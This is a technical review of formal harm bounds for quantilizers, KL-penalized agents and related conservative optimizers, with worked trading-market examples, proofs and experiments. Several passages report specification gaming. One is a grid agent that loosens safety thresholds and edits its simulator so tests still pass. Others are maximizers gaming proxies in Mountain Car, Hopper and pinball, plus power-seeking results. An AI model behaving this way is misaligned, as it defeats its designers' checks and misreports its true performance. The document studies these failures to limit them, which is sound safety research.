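# Formal bounds on the harm done by quantilizing, pessimistic and imitation-bounded agents

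## The problem and the common form of the bounds

Some proposed designs for AI agents come with a theorem that limits the agent's expected harm, which is the average harm of its possible actions, weighted by how likely it is to take each one. The limit depends on how far the agent departs from behaviour that people already trust. The best known design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Others penalize the agent for straying from trusted behaviour, have it imitate a person and ask for help when unsure, or have it plan for the worst world it considers plausible. They all start from the problem that designers can rarely write down everything they want an agent to care about.

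In the abstract of the quantilizer paper, which MIRI's *New paper* reprints, Taylor imagined an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose goal leaves out whether its trades cause a crash. A maximizer is an agent that takes whichever action has the highest expected score. If betting against the market and then setting off a panic would earn one dollar more than the best ordinary strategy, a maximizer with this goal would set off the panic. It would do so without ill will or any mistake about the facts, because its goal gives the crash no weight.

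### Maximizing an incomplete goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general version of the story, in which people value several features of the world, resources are limited, and the agent's goal includes only some of those features. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* works through an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, but the agent's goal is happiness alone. Neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y from exceeding 20. If the agent starts at x = y = 3, true utility is 6. As long as any beauty remains, the agent can give some up for a little more happiness, so it ends with no beauty and happiness of about 4.25, which lowers true utility to about 4.25.

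Only the floor at zero stops the damage there. If the floor for beauty is moved to −100, the agent gives up another hundred units of beauty for 0.07 more happiness, ending with happiness of about 4.32 and a true utility of about −96. A maximizer can do unlimited hidden harm in the sense that only the world, and nothing in its goal, limits the harm. Neth rightly objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem yields a disaster only where the floor is low enough. For example, with both floors at zero and a start at x = y = 2, the same agent raises true utility from 4 to 4.25.

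Catastrophe is possible even when reward is bounded below. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) keep the true reward between −1 and 1. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold that an agent ignorant of both its environment and its designers' wishes could meet. They prove that a sufficiently capable maximizer stays above that threshold only if its designers supply a prohibitive amount of information about what they want. The proof relies on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about the value of others, except possibly those in the same cluster.

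Their example is easier to accept than the assumption. An agent maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. It cuts outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could patch either trick once they knew of it, but they could not list all such tricks in advance.

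An agent can also fail when its goal is only slightly wrong. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the reward is correct everywhere except at one intermediate state on the way to the real goal, where the agent earns a twentieth of what it earns at the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must go a very long time without reward, so it gets the best average score by staying at the intermediate state forever. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), the danger comes from rare and extreme errors. When the gap between the measure and the true goal has a long tail of such errors, optimizing the measure can work against the goal.

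### Trusting a record of behaviour

A trading firm that cannot list every way to crash a market may still have years of records of human traders who have never, or almost never, crashed it. Law, habit, small positions and fear of dismissal may all have played a part. The firm does not need to know which of these mattered, because the records reflect all of their effects, even if nobody wrote the causes down.

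Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turned this thought into the condition that a teacher must demonstrate whatever the explicit instructions leave out. Formally, the part of the designers' wishes that the instructions omit must have an expected value of at least −k under the demonstrated behaviour, for some known number k. Neth offers a related reason to see some value in the status quo. If a neglected feature of the world is in reasonable shape now, and driving it to its minimum would leave everyone worse off than today, then relentlessly pursuing the measured features must eventually be worse than doing nothing.

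Neither argument requires the past behaviour to be good. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the trusted people avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, so the firm's traders may be mediocre at making money. Their record is evidence only about the conditions that produced it, because an order that is harmless from a small account may be harmful from a fund a thousand times larger.

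The *proxy utility* is the score that designers tell the agent to raise, and it omits some of what they care about. The *hidden cost* of an action is the harm that the proxy utility leaves out, so true utility equals proxy utility minus hidden cost. In a 2016 post, *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor treated the proxy as an estimate of the true utility that does not overshoot by much on average over trusted behaviour. Below, hidden cost is never negative except where a theorem allows it. If it could be negative, large uncounted benefits from some trusted actions could offset large uncounted harms from others in the average, and an agent could pick out the harmful ones. Carey proved that if hidden cost has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

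The *demonstrator* is the person or policy whose behaviour people trust not to cause the harm in question. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A *mentor* is a demonstrator whom the agent can ask to choose an action while it is running. The *base distribution*, or *base*, is the probability distribution over actions or policies from which we measure the agent's departure. Ideally, the base is the demonstrator's distribution. If designers instead use a model fitted to the demonstrator's behaviour, that model is a *learned base*.

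### Measuring the departure

We use the same example for every bound. Under the base, a harmful action with a hidden cost of 1,000 (in arbitrary units) has probability 1 in 100,000, and all other actions have no hidden cost. The expected hidden cost under the base is 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01.

Lump the other actions together, so that there are two outcomes, harmful and harmless. Write b for the base's probability of harm and p for the agent's. There are three common ways to measure how far the agent has moved:

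- The probability ratio of an action is the agent's probability of it divided by the base's, here p/b for the harmful action. A *ratio cap* is an upper limit on this ratio that holds for every action.
- The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the agent from the base is the logarithm of that ratio, averaged over what the agent does: p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.
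- The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, here |p − b|.

| Agent's probability of the harmful action | Expected hidden cost | Ratio p/b | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (as in the base) | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.0036 | 0.00099 |
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 50,000 | 5.06 | 0.49999 |
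| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 11.51 | 0.99999 |

In the row for 1 in 1,000, expected harm has risen a hundredfold, but someone reading only the last two columns would think the agent was nearly a copy of the base. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping the base and the agent in the same row gives 0.0009. In the original order, it becomes infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action that the base rules out, whereas total variation distance changes little if that probability is small.

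The theorems in this field share a form. Expected hidden cost under the agent is at most some function of two things, the expected hidden cost under the base and the size of the departure:

E_agent[cost] ≤ F(E_base[cost], departure)

With a ratio cap, the bound is the cap times the base's expected cost. If the base's expected cost is 0.01, a cap of 100 gives a limit of 1. A quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction q of the base as ranked by proxy utility, has a cap of 1/q. Other measures of departure from the base give other functions of its expected cost. Some theorems limit the probability of a bad event, which is the expected cost when the cost is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

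This form is attractive because nobody has to identify the harmful action. Under a ratio cap of 100, expected cost is at most 1 for every hidden cost that averages no more than 0.01 under the base, including harms no designer has thought of. But designers must know how much harm the base does and how far the agent has moved from it. The bound can also be *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but excludes nothing. With the same base average, a ratio cap of 200,000 limits expected cost to 2,000, which is vacuous if the worst possible action has a cost of 1,000.

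### What designers know about the base

The theorems differ most in what they assume about access to the demonstrator.

The simplest assumption is that designers know the base exactly and can compute its true probabilities or sample from them. Taylor's quantilizer theorem makes this assumption, which suits a base written as a formula or program but rarely one that is a human being.

A weaker and more realistic assumption is that designers have only a record of what the demonstrator did and must learn the base from it. Carey's quantilizers, for example, trained on recorded runs of play without access to the distribution behind them, and Carey lists this among the errors that may undo the theoretical guarantee. The difference between a known base and a learned one is easy to miss with language models, because developers can compute the exact probability that a model gives to any sentence. A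 theorem about an exactly known base therefore applies directly, with the model as the base. But designers had reason to trust the people whose writing the model learned to predict, not necessarily the model itself. Cohen and colleagues start from the problem that an agent can stay close to the model without staying close to those people.

Bayesian updating is the standard formal account of learning a base. The learner begins with a set of candidate models of the demonstrator and a prior probability for each. It multiplies each prior by the probability that the model assigned to the recorded behaviour, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. If two models have equal priors, and one puts the probability of the harmful action at 1 in 100,000 while the other puts it at 1 in 1,000, the second still has a posterior probability of 27 per cent after 1,000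 harmless actions. The learner's averaged prediction of harm is then about 28 in 100,000. Theorems about such learners commonly assume *realizability*, which means that the true demonstrator, or the true world, is among the candidates and has some prior probability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that without this assumption a Bayesian learner still predicts nearly as well as the best model in its set, but its posterior can swing back and forth forever and its probabilities need not match real frequencies. The mismatch is the more serious failure for anyone trying to bound the chance of a rare disaster. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that realizability holds for any agent smaller than the world it lives in. Even a human trader's mind is hard to include in a list of candidate models.

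The remaining possibility is that the demonstrator is still available to answer questions, which makes that person a mentor. When the record of demonstrations doesn't cover a situation, the agent can safely decline to act and let the mentor choose. This requires someone to be on hand, and in a market where prices change within milliseconds, the answer may come too late to be useful.

### Chronology

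The index page *Quantilization* on the discussion forum LessWrong lists Taylor's first post on quantilizers under September 2015. The paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, appeared at a workshop of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2016. Tom Everitt and colleagues included a quantilizing agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), and Carey's experiments followed in 2019. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter began the work on pessimistic agents in 2020 with *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), they and Neel Nanda studied imitators that ask for help. Cohen and colleagues' paper on learned bases and Kwa and colleagues' work on "catastrophic Goodhart" both date from 2024. Marklund and colleagues' paper appeared in 2026, as did *Tail-Aware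 Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, which considers alternatives to KL divergence.

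## Quantilizers: a cap on how much more likely any action becomes

Taylor's quantilizer scores actions just as a maximizer does, but it uses the scores only to decide which part of the base distribution to sample from. Its designers supply the base, the proxy utility and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent then takes three steps:

1. Rank the actions by expected proxy utility, best first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the base's probabilities, until the total reaches q, and discard everything below that point.
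3. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to the base probability that each contributed to the total.

Suppose the base gives the three best-scoring actions probabilities of 4, 3 and 10 per cent, in order from the best, and q is 0.1. The agent keeps the top 10 percentage points, taking all 4 from the first action, all 3 from the second and only 3 of the 10 from the third. It then chooses these actions with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The first two are now ten times as likely as they were under the base, and the third is three times as likely.

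With q = 1, the agent copies the base. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer confined to actions the base can produce.

Designers can approximate a quantilizer without listing every action. They can draw 10,000 actions from the base, score them, keep the best 100 and let the agent pick one of those at random. No action can become more than 100 times as likely, because the agent picks any given draw with a probability of at most 1 in 100, and the average number of times an action appears among the draws is 10,000 times its base probability. (Keeping only the best draw gives best-of-n sampling.) The method takes a lot of computation when q is very small, since a q of one in a million requires millions of draws.

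### The bound

Write B(a) for the base's probability of action a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's, and c(a) for the hidden cost. The quantilizer divides each kept probability by q, or by less than that in effect at the cut-off, and sets the rest to zero. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q

which is a ratio cap of 1/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ B(a)c(a)/q = E_B[c]/q

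Multiplying by c(a) preserves the inequality only if c(a) is not negative. This is the only step where Taylor's bound depends on the sign of the hidden cost.

In the running example, the worst case is that the harmful action, which has a base probability of 1 in 100,000, has the highest proxy score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then takes it with probability 1 in 1,000, for an expected harm of 1. A maximizer would always take it, for an expected harm of 1,000. If the harmful action falls outside the top 1 per cent, the quantilizer never takes it.

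Suppose that proxy utility under the base is spread evenly from 0 to 100, in the same units as the cost. The average proxy utility over the top fraction q is then 100 − 50q. Subtracting the highest possible hidden cost gives the level of true utility that designers are guaranteed.

| q | Average proxy utility | Highest probability of the harmful action | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true utility |
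|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 49.99 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 94.9 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 0.001 | 1 | 98.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 0.01 | 10 | 89.95 |
| 0.0001 | 99.995 | 0.1 | 100 | about 0 |
| 0.00001 | nearly 100 | 1 | 1,000 | about −900 |

The best guarantee comes at q of about 0.014. Below that, the agent gains almost no further proxy utility, while the possible harm keeps growing in proportion to 1/q. At q = 0.0001, a cautious designer might do just as well to leave the agent switched off. The best q depends heavily on how proxy scores vary across actions. If all actions scored about the same, moving away from the base distribution would add risk for no gain, and plain imitation would be best.

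### Why no other strategy has a better trade-off

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal when designers know the base distribution's expected hidden cost but nothing else about how that cost is distributed across actions. In the proof, an adversary chooses the hidden cost after seeing the agent's strategy.

Let k be the expected cost under the base distribution, and let S be any strategy. The adversary picks the action whose probability S raises by the largest factor, t, and gives it a cost of k divided by its base probability. Every other action costs zero. The expected cost under the base distribution is still k, as the designers were told, but under S it is tk. The ratio-cap argument shows that it cannot be higher than tk, so the worst case for any strategy depends only on its largest probability ratio.

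To earn the most proxy utility without exceeding a ratio of t anywhere, the agent should give the best-scoring action t times its base probability, the most the cap allows. It should then do the same for the next best action, and continue until the probabilities sum to 1. Moving probability from a higher-scoring action to a lower-scoring one could only reduce the average score. This strategy is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

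The theorem can be illustrated by comparing the quantilizer with an agent that copies the base almost all the time but takes the top-scoring action with an extra probability of about 1 in 1,000. If that action is the harmful one, its probability has risen a hundredfold, so the agent has the same worst case as a 0.01-quantilizer. But because the agent raises the probability of only one action, its proxy utility averages about 50.05 with the spread in the table, compared with 99.5 for the quantilizer.

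If an agent gives any positive probability to an action that has zero probability under the base, the adversary can make that action arbitrarily harmful, so no bound exists. Carey pointed out that many methods for blending imitation with maximization have this problem. An agent that picks the single action with the highest weighted sum of proxy utility and resemblance to the demonstrator has no guarantee when actions form a continuum, such as the exact force on a joint. Each individual action then has zero probability under the base, so the ratio of the agent's probability to the base probability is infinite for whichever action it picks.

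The optimality result assumes that designers don't know which actions are harmful, and designers who know more can do better. For example, if a firm knew that only orders above a certain size could crash the market, it could forbid those orders and maximize over the rest.

### Hidden benefits

Everything so far assumes that the proxy utility can only overstate how good an action is. Carey dropped this assumption in what he called the robust reward problem. There, true utility is the proxy utility U plus a hidden reward I, which is the hidden cost with its sign reversed and may be positive or negative. Given that the demonstrator's hidden reward averages at least −k, designers want the strategy with the best guaranteed performance over every hidden reward consistent with that bound. The best strategy depends on which values the hidden reward can take.

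*Hidden reward has a ceiling.* If I can never exceed some number m, a quantilizer still gives the best guarantee, for a suitable q. (That q may be 1.) True utility is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q − m(1 − q)/q

With m = 0 this is Taylor's bound. Even a small ceiling can greatly increase the possible loss. In the running example, where k and q are both 0.01, allowing a hidden benefit of just 1 unit per action raises the possible loss from 1 to 100. The average can still be −0.01 if nearly every action carries a benefit of 1 and rare harms average about 1 per action across all actions. A quantilizer that drops the beneficial actions can then make those harms a hundred times as common.

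*Hidden reward has a floor but no ceiling.* If the hidden reward I can never fall below −m, maximizing guarantees the highest available proxy utility minus m, and imitation guarantees the base's average proxy utility minus k. Carey proves that no strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these two. Suppose the proxy utility again runs evenly from 0 to 100. If the worst hidden harm is 20, maximizing guarantees 80, compared with 49.99 for imitation. If the worst harm is 1,000, imitation has the better guarantee, and a quantilizer between the two can't improve on it.

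If hidden reward can be positive or negative and has no limit on its size, an adversary can make any agent that doesn't exactly imitate the base do arbitrarily worse than the base. The adversary puts a large harm on an action that the agent has made more likely and a matching benefit on one it has made less likely. Suppose the base chooses between two actions with equal probability and the agent chooses them 60 and 40 per cent of the time. A hidden reward of −M on the first and +M on the second averages zero under the base and −0.2M under the agent, for any M.

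These cases matter for any demonstrator who does good without being told to. Suppose that a firm's traders buy during a panic on 1 per cent of occasions, which steadies the market and has a hidden benefit of 100. On another 1 per cent they sell during a panic, which unsettles the market and has a hidden harm of 100. Their average hidden effect is zero, so their record looks harmless. But buying in a panic tends to score badly on short-term profit, and selling may score very well. If the sales fill the top 1 per cent of the profit ranking, a 0.01-quantilizer will always sell into a panic, causing a harm of 100 each time.

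Designers can repair the bound by measuring the harm an action does compared with doing nothing, and counting helpful actions as zero so that benefits can't cancel harms. The traders' expected harm is then 1, and the quantilizer's limit is 100, which is exactly the harm it does in the example. The guarantee is correct again, but it is much weaker than the traders' original average suggested. Taylor recognized the difficulty in the original paper. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This may be common if small everyday choices have large consequences years later, good and bad in roughly equal measure. A ceiling on hidden reward is hard to defend for tasks with consequences on that scale, but easier to defend for a narrow task in which the designers have listed the benefits and worry about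 side effects.

### Experiments

Early experiments did not use a demonstrator. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, the agent moved around a five-by-five grid with up to four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. The quantilizing agent explored until it had visited every tile, then picked at random among the tiles whose apparent reward exceeded a threshold, and stayed there. In effect, its base distribution was uniform over tiles.

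With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward below 0.01. The quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.765, above the theoretical guaranteed minimum of 0.64, which applies when at least a fifth of the tiles pass the threshold. With one goal tile, that condition fails, and the agent averaged only 0.049 with the same threshold and 0.378 with a threshold of 0.2. Results varied widely between runs, as expected, because the agent picks a tile at random and then stays there.

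Everitt and colleagues found a problem with extending this to whole policies. If there are many ways to reach a single corrupt state, many policies score well by visiting it, and sampling among high-scoring policies gives no protection. Their general version therefore samples policies that get their reward from different states. It is impractical to compute, and they left others to find a usable approximation.

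Carey's experiments of 2019 brought in human demonstrations and harder tasks, each with a proxy chosen because agents could game it:

- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finishing line, and true performance falls by 1 for every time step it takes. The proxy was how far right the car was. The demonstrations were 901 runs that the experimenter played by hand.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns its true score by staying up and moving forward. The proxy was how far it leaned forward. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 runs in about four hours.
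- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the hidden cost was the share of time that the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, where a player can collect points indefinitely. The demonstrations were 380 games from an existing collection of human play.

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded runs by proxy score, kept the top fraction and trained a network to imitate those runs. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the runs and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy.

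The maximizers all gamed their proxies. The car sat on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01. Quantilizers with larger q did not do much better than the imitator in Hopper, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

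Comparing quantilizing with imitation is more informative than comparing it with maximizing, because anyone with the demonstrations could simply imitate them, and Carey chose the proxies to make a maximizer fail. The results also fit the theory poorly. Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, but only Video Pinball had a guarantee, because it was the only task whose hidden reward had a ceiling. One likely reason is the shortage of pinball data. The top 1 per cent of 3,835 runs is 38, but the top 1 per cent of 380 pinball games is about four, which is very little for a deep network to learn from. Hopper's proxy was also helpful over the range that people demonstrated, because players who leaned further forward tended to perform better.

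Later work has mostly tested related methods. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) fits one model to recorded behaviour and another to the value of actions, then uses a quantile of the estimated values to filter which actions to imitate. The method closely resembles quantilizing, but the agent learns from the correct reward, so the results do not show what happens with a faulty proxy. A project at the 2023 AI Safety Camp aimed to investigate variations on the quantilizer, but according to its *AISC team report*, the team spent most of its time on foundations and toy examples. The literature seems to contain no direct successor to Carey's comparison, with a faulty proxy and an imitation baseline.

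*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies agents that imitate only the recorded runs that count as successes, for instance because their score passed a threshold. This is close to quantilizing over whole runs. The paper gives an exact formula for the effect of defining success by a proxy. In a given situation, the agent's improvement over the base equals the improvement it would get by imitating true successes, multiplied by two factors. The first is the correlation, under the base, between how much better than average each action is by the true measure and by the proxy. The second is larger when the choice of action influences the proxy more than the true measure. An imperfect proxy can therefore still help, but if the correlation is negative, it makes the agent worse than the demonstrator. A similar effect may explain the results in Hopper, where the correlation among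 human players was positive.

### Is a quantilizer only a weak optimizer?

One objection is that quantilizing amounts to maximizing with a limited output. According to this argument, a maximizer that can describe its chosen strategy in only n bits does as well at any goal as a quantilizer with q = 2^−n, up to a constant number of extra bits. A q of 0.01 corresponds to between six and seven bits.

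The argument compares a quantilizer with a maximizer that can output only a few bits. A fixed pseudo-random procedure can generate a long list of strategies that is a fair sample of the base distribution. About one entry in 100 is in the top 1 per cent, so the maximizer can probably find one within the first few hundred and give its position in a few more than seven bits. Conversely, fewer than 2^(n+1) strategies can be written in n bits or less. If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, the best of these has a reasonable share of the probability, and a quantilizer with q slightly below that share must do at least as well. Safety researchers had already considered restricting a powerful AI's output and mostly found it unsatisfactory, so on this view they should find quantilizing equally unsatisfactory.

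The equivalence concerns proxy utility, but quantilizers are meant to limit hidden cost. An agent that picks the best of 100 strategies drawn afresh from human behaviour has a ratio cap of 100. An agent that can use any code for its seven bits has no such cap, because a very short message can describe something no human trader would do, such as "sell everything now". The two agents can therefore achieve the same proxy utility while differing greatly in the harm they risk.

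Weak optimization can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues proved that, however little information designers can convey about the true reward, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent performs better than is possible without that information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It proves only that such a proxy exists, so designers still have to find both the proxy and the right degree of constraint.

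### Where the harm lies

The bound limits expected harm however harm is distributed across actions, but how useful a quantilizer is depends on that distribution. It works best when many actions score well and do little harm, and the harmful ones are a small fraction at the very top of the ranking. The quantilizer then samples mostly from good actions. If q is too large, it includes so many mediocre actions that it hardly improves on the base distribution. If q is too small, it may sample only the harmful actions at the top. If only harmful actions can score well on the proxy, no choice of q helps.

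Suppose that every action in the top 1 per cent has a hidden cost of 1,000. The base's expected cost is then at least 10, and the bound for q = 0.01 is at least 1,000, which is true but uninformative. The theorem still holds, but its premise of a low-cost base is false. A toy calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that a small shift away from the base can do damage in such cases. The base had a true reward of about 0.31. When the proxy's errors lay close to the base's usual behaviour, a method that could shift the distribution only by a limited amount lowered the true reward to about 0.04, while the proxy reward rose to 0.87. With another proxy, which favoured outputs that were rare under the base, the same method raised the true reward to 0.60. An unrestricted optimizer using that proxy peaked at a true reward of about 0.67 and later fell to 0.40.

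One suggested remedy is to sample from the actions whose score comes within some percentage of the best, however small a fraction of the base they make up. This keeps mediocre actions out but gives up the fixed cap. If only one action in a million scores that close to the best, the agent makes it a million times as likely. Another remedy is to arrange the task so that a safe, high-scoring policy certainly exists. For example, designers might ask for a single paperclip, give no credit for further ones, and leave wire and simple tools within reach. Many policies close to the obvious one should also be safe and score nearly as well, so the top fraction would consist mainly of them. This still relies on the designers judging correctly that the easy route exists, which people can do fairly well for paperclips.

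### Choosing q, the base and the successor

Demski and Garrabrant accept the bound but question how designers would choose q. In principle, if the base's expected error is c and the designers will tolerate an expected error of r, they set q = c/r. With c = 0.01 and r = 1, this gives the running example's q of 0.01. But Demski and Garrabrant see no clear way to estimate c or select r. They also worry that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows until something fails, perhaps suddenly.

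Estimating c is hard because the harms are rare. A firm that has watched 10,000 harmless trades can be 95 per cent confident only that the probability of harm is below about 3 in 10,000. If the harm would cost 1,000, the base's expected cost could be 0.3, which would raise the limit for a 0.01-quantilizer from 1 to 30.

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) partly answers this by proposing to choose q from a generalization bound, a statistical limit on how far a learned proxy is likely to be wrong on new cases. The agent would then optimize hard only where the proxy is reliable. The difficulty now lies in the generalization bound, and an average error may be a poor guide to the extremes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on what happens as the selected top fraction shrinks towards zero. If the true goal has heavier tails than the proxy's error,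 so that extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, selecting harder keeps helping. As the error's tails grow heavier, further selection becomes useless and then harmful. Designers would need to know which case holds in the region where they have the least data.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that conservative optimization restricts all planning and execution, and does not expect the added safety to justify this. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a different way to prevent reward hacking, considers quantilizing a workable alternative where the distribution of returns is reliable, but lists as a drawback that "good enough" is hard to assess.

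The other missing input is a trusted base distribution. A uniform base does not guard against power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers a simplified Pac-Man game in which the agent either dies at once or survives to reach one of two fruits. However utilities are assigned to the three outcomes, at least twice as many ways of shuffling them lead an agent to favour survival as to favour death, because survival keeps more outcomes open. Turner and Tadepalli proved that this tendency holds for quantilizers with a uniform base as well as for maximizers. To keep a quantilizer from grabbing resources, designers therefore need a base in which grabbing resources is rare. A record of human behaviour may have that property, though designers who use one are relying on a learned base.

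Demski and Garrabrant's remaining worry is that a quantilizer that improves itself or builds another agent has no special reason to make the new agent a quantilizer too. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper contains a reply to a closely related objection, that an agent content with a good-enough result might get it by building a maximizer. If handing decisions to a maximizer has a very low probability under the base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to do it, however well it would score. If that base probability is one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 on a single decision.

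The reply depends on the one-in-a-million figure being right. Engineers often write optimizing software, mostly without harm, because the software is weak or someone is watching it. If the demonstrators set up such software on one occasion in a hundred, the cap allows a 0.01-quantilizer to do so every time. The bound still applies to any resulting harm, but the base distribution's expected cost has to include what the software would do when the quantilizer builds it. The demonstrators' record contains only what happened when they built it themselves.

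## KL, chi-squared and other measures of departure

Outside the work on quantilizers, developers usually keep an agent near its base by penalizing KL divergence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's judgements of a language model's answers. They then train the language model to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model.

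Every measure of departure gives some limit on harm, but the limits differ widely. To compare them, suppose designers know the base exactly and set each budget just large enough to admit a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Relative to the base, this quantilizer has a largest probability ratio of 100, a KL divergence of log 100 (about 4.6 nats; all logarithms here are natural), and a total variation distance of 0.99.

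### KL divergence limits an average

Let b be the base's probability of some bad event and p the agent's. Merging all outcomes into two, the bad event and everything else, can only lower the KL divergence, so

KL ≥ p log(p/b) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − b))

The right-hand side equals p log(1/b) + (1 − p) log(1/(1 − b)) − h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The middle term is never negative and h(p) is never more than log 2. KL is therefore at least p log(1/b) − log 2, which rearranges to

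p ≤ (KL + log 2)/log(1/b)

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives an equivalent inequality and extends it to averages. For a cost c between 0 and M, the agent's expected cost is at most M(KL + log 2)/log(M/E_base[c]).

In the running example, a KL budget of log 100 limits the probability of the harmful action to at most (4.61 + 0.69)/11.51, or 46 per cent. An agent can reach this bound, because taking the harmful action 46 per cent of the time, for an expected cost of 460, just fits the budget. A ratio cap of 100 allows a probability of at most 0.1 per cent and an expected cost of 1.

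The gap is this large because KL divergence limits the average of the log ratio, while a cap limits the ratio for every action. The agent in the example makes the harmful action 46,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of 46,000 is only 10.7. It takes that action 46 per cent of the time, and its log ratio on harmless actions is slightly negative, so the average comes to 4.6.

Because of the logarithm, the KL limit also falls only slowly as the base becomes safer. If the harmful action's base probability falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, the KL limit only halves, to 23 per cent. Under a ratio cap of 100, the limit falls to 1 in 100 million.

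A small enough KL budget gives a strong guarantee, but designers have to solve the two-outcome inequality exactly, because the simpler formula never gives a bound below 6 per cent in this example. Keeping the probability of the harmful action at 0.1 per cent requires a budget of 0.0036 nats. If proxy utility is spread evenly from 0 to 100 under the base distribution, an agent with that budget can raise the average only from 50 to about 52.5. A quantilizer with the same guarantee averages 99.5.

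In practice, developers more often subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence, than impose a budget. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each action's base probability by exp(proxy utility/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The change in an action's probability therefore depends on the size of its proxy utility, whereas a quantilizer uses only the action's rank. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this reweighting as a Bayesian update with the base as prior and the reward as evidence.

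Suppose β = 1, the scores have the same even spread, and a harmful action has base probability 1 in 100,000. If it scores 100, level with the best harmless actions, the agent takes it 0.1 per cent of the time, just as the quantilizer would. If it scores 107, the agent takes it 52 per cent of the time, and at 110, 96 per cent, while the quantilizer's rate stays at 0.1 per cent. A KL penalty can therefore behave much like a ratio cap while no action has an unusually high score, but abruptly stop doing so once one does.

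### Chi-squared and Rényi divergences

The chi-squared divergence (χ²) is the average, under the base, of the squared difference between the probability ratio and 1. Write P(a) for the agent's probability of action a and B(a) for the base's. The extra expected cost is

E_agent[c] − E_base[c] = Σ B(a) (P(a)/B(a) − 1) (c(a) − E_base[c])

Subtracting E_base[c] inside the sum changes nothing, because P(a)/B(a) − 1 averages zero under the base. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two mean squares. Here those are χ² and the variance of the cost under the base, so

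E_agent[c] ≤ E_base[c] + √(χ² × Var_base(c))

In the running example, the cost has a variance of about 10 and the 0.01-quantilizer has a χ² of 99. The extra expected cost is therefore at most √(99 × 10), or about 31, and the probability of the harmful action is at most about 3.1 per cent.

This derivation doesn't require the cost to be non-negative, so the bound covers the traders whose occasional benefits and harms in a panic cancelled out on average. Their hidden effect has a variance of 200, so a χ² of 99 limits the extra harm to about 141, compared with the quantilizer's actual harm of 100. But to use the bound, designers have to know the variance of the cost under the base, which for rare disasters is even harder to estimate than the average.

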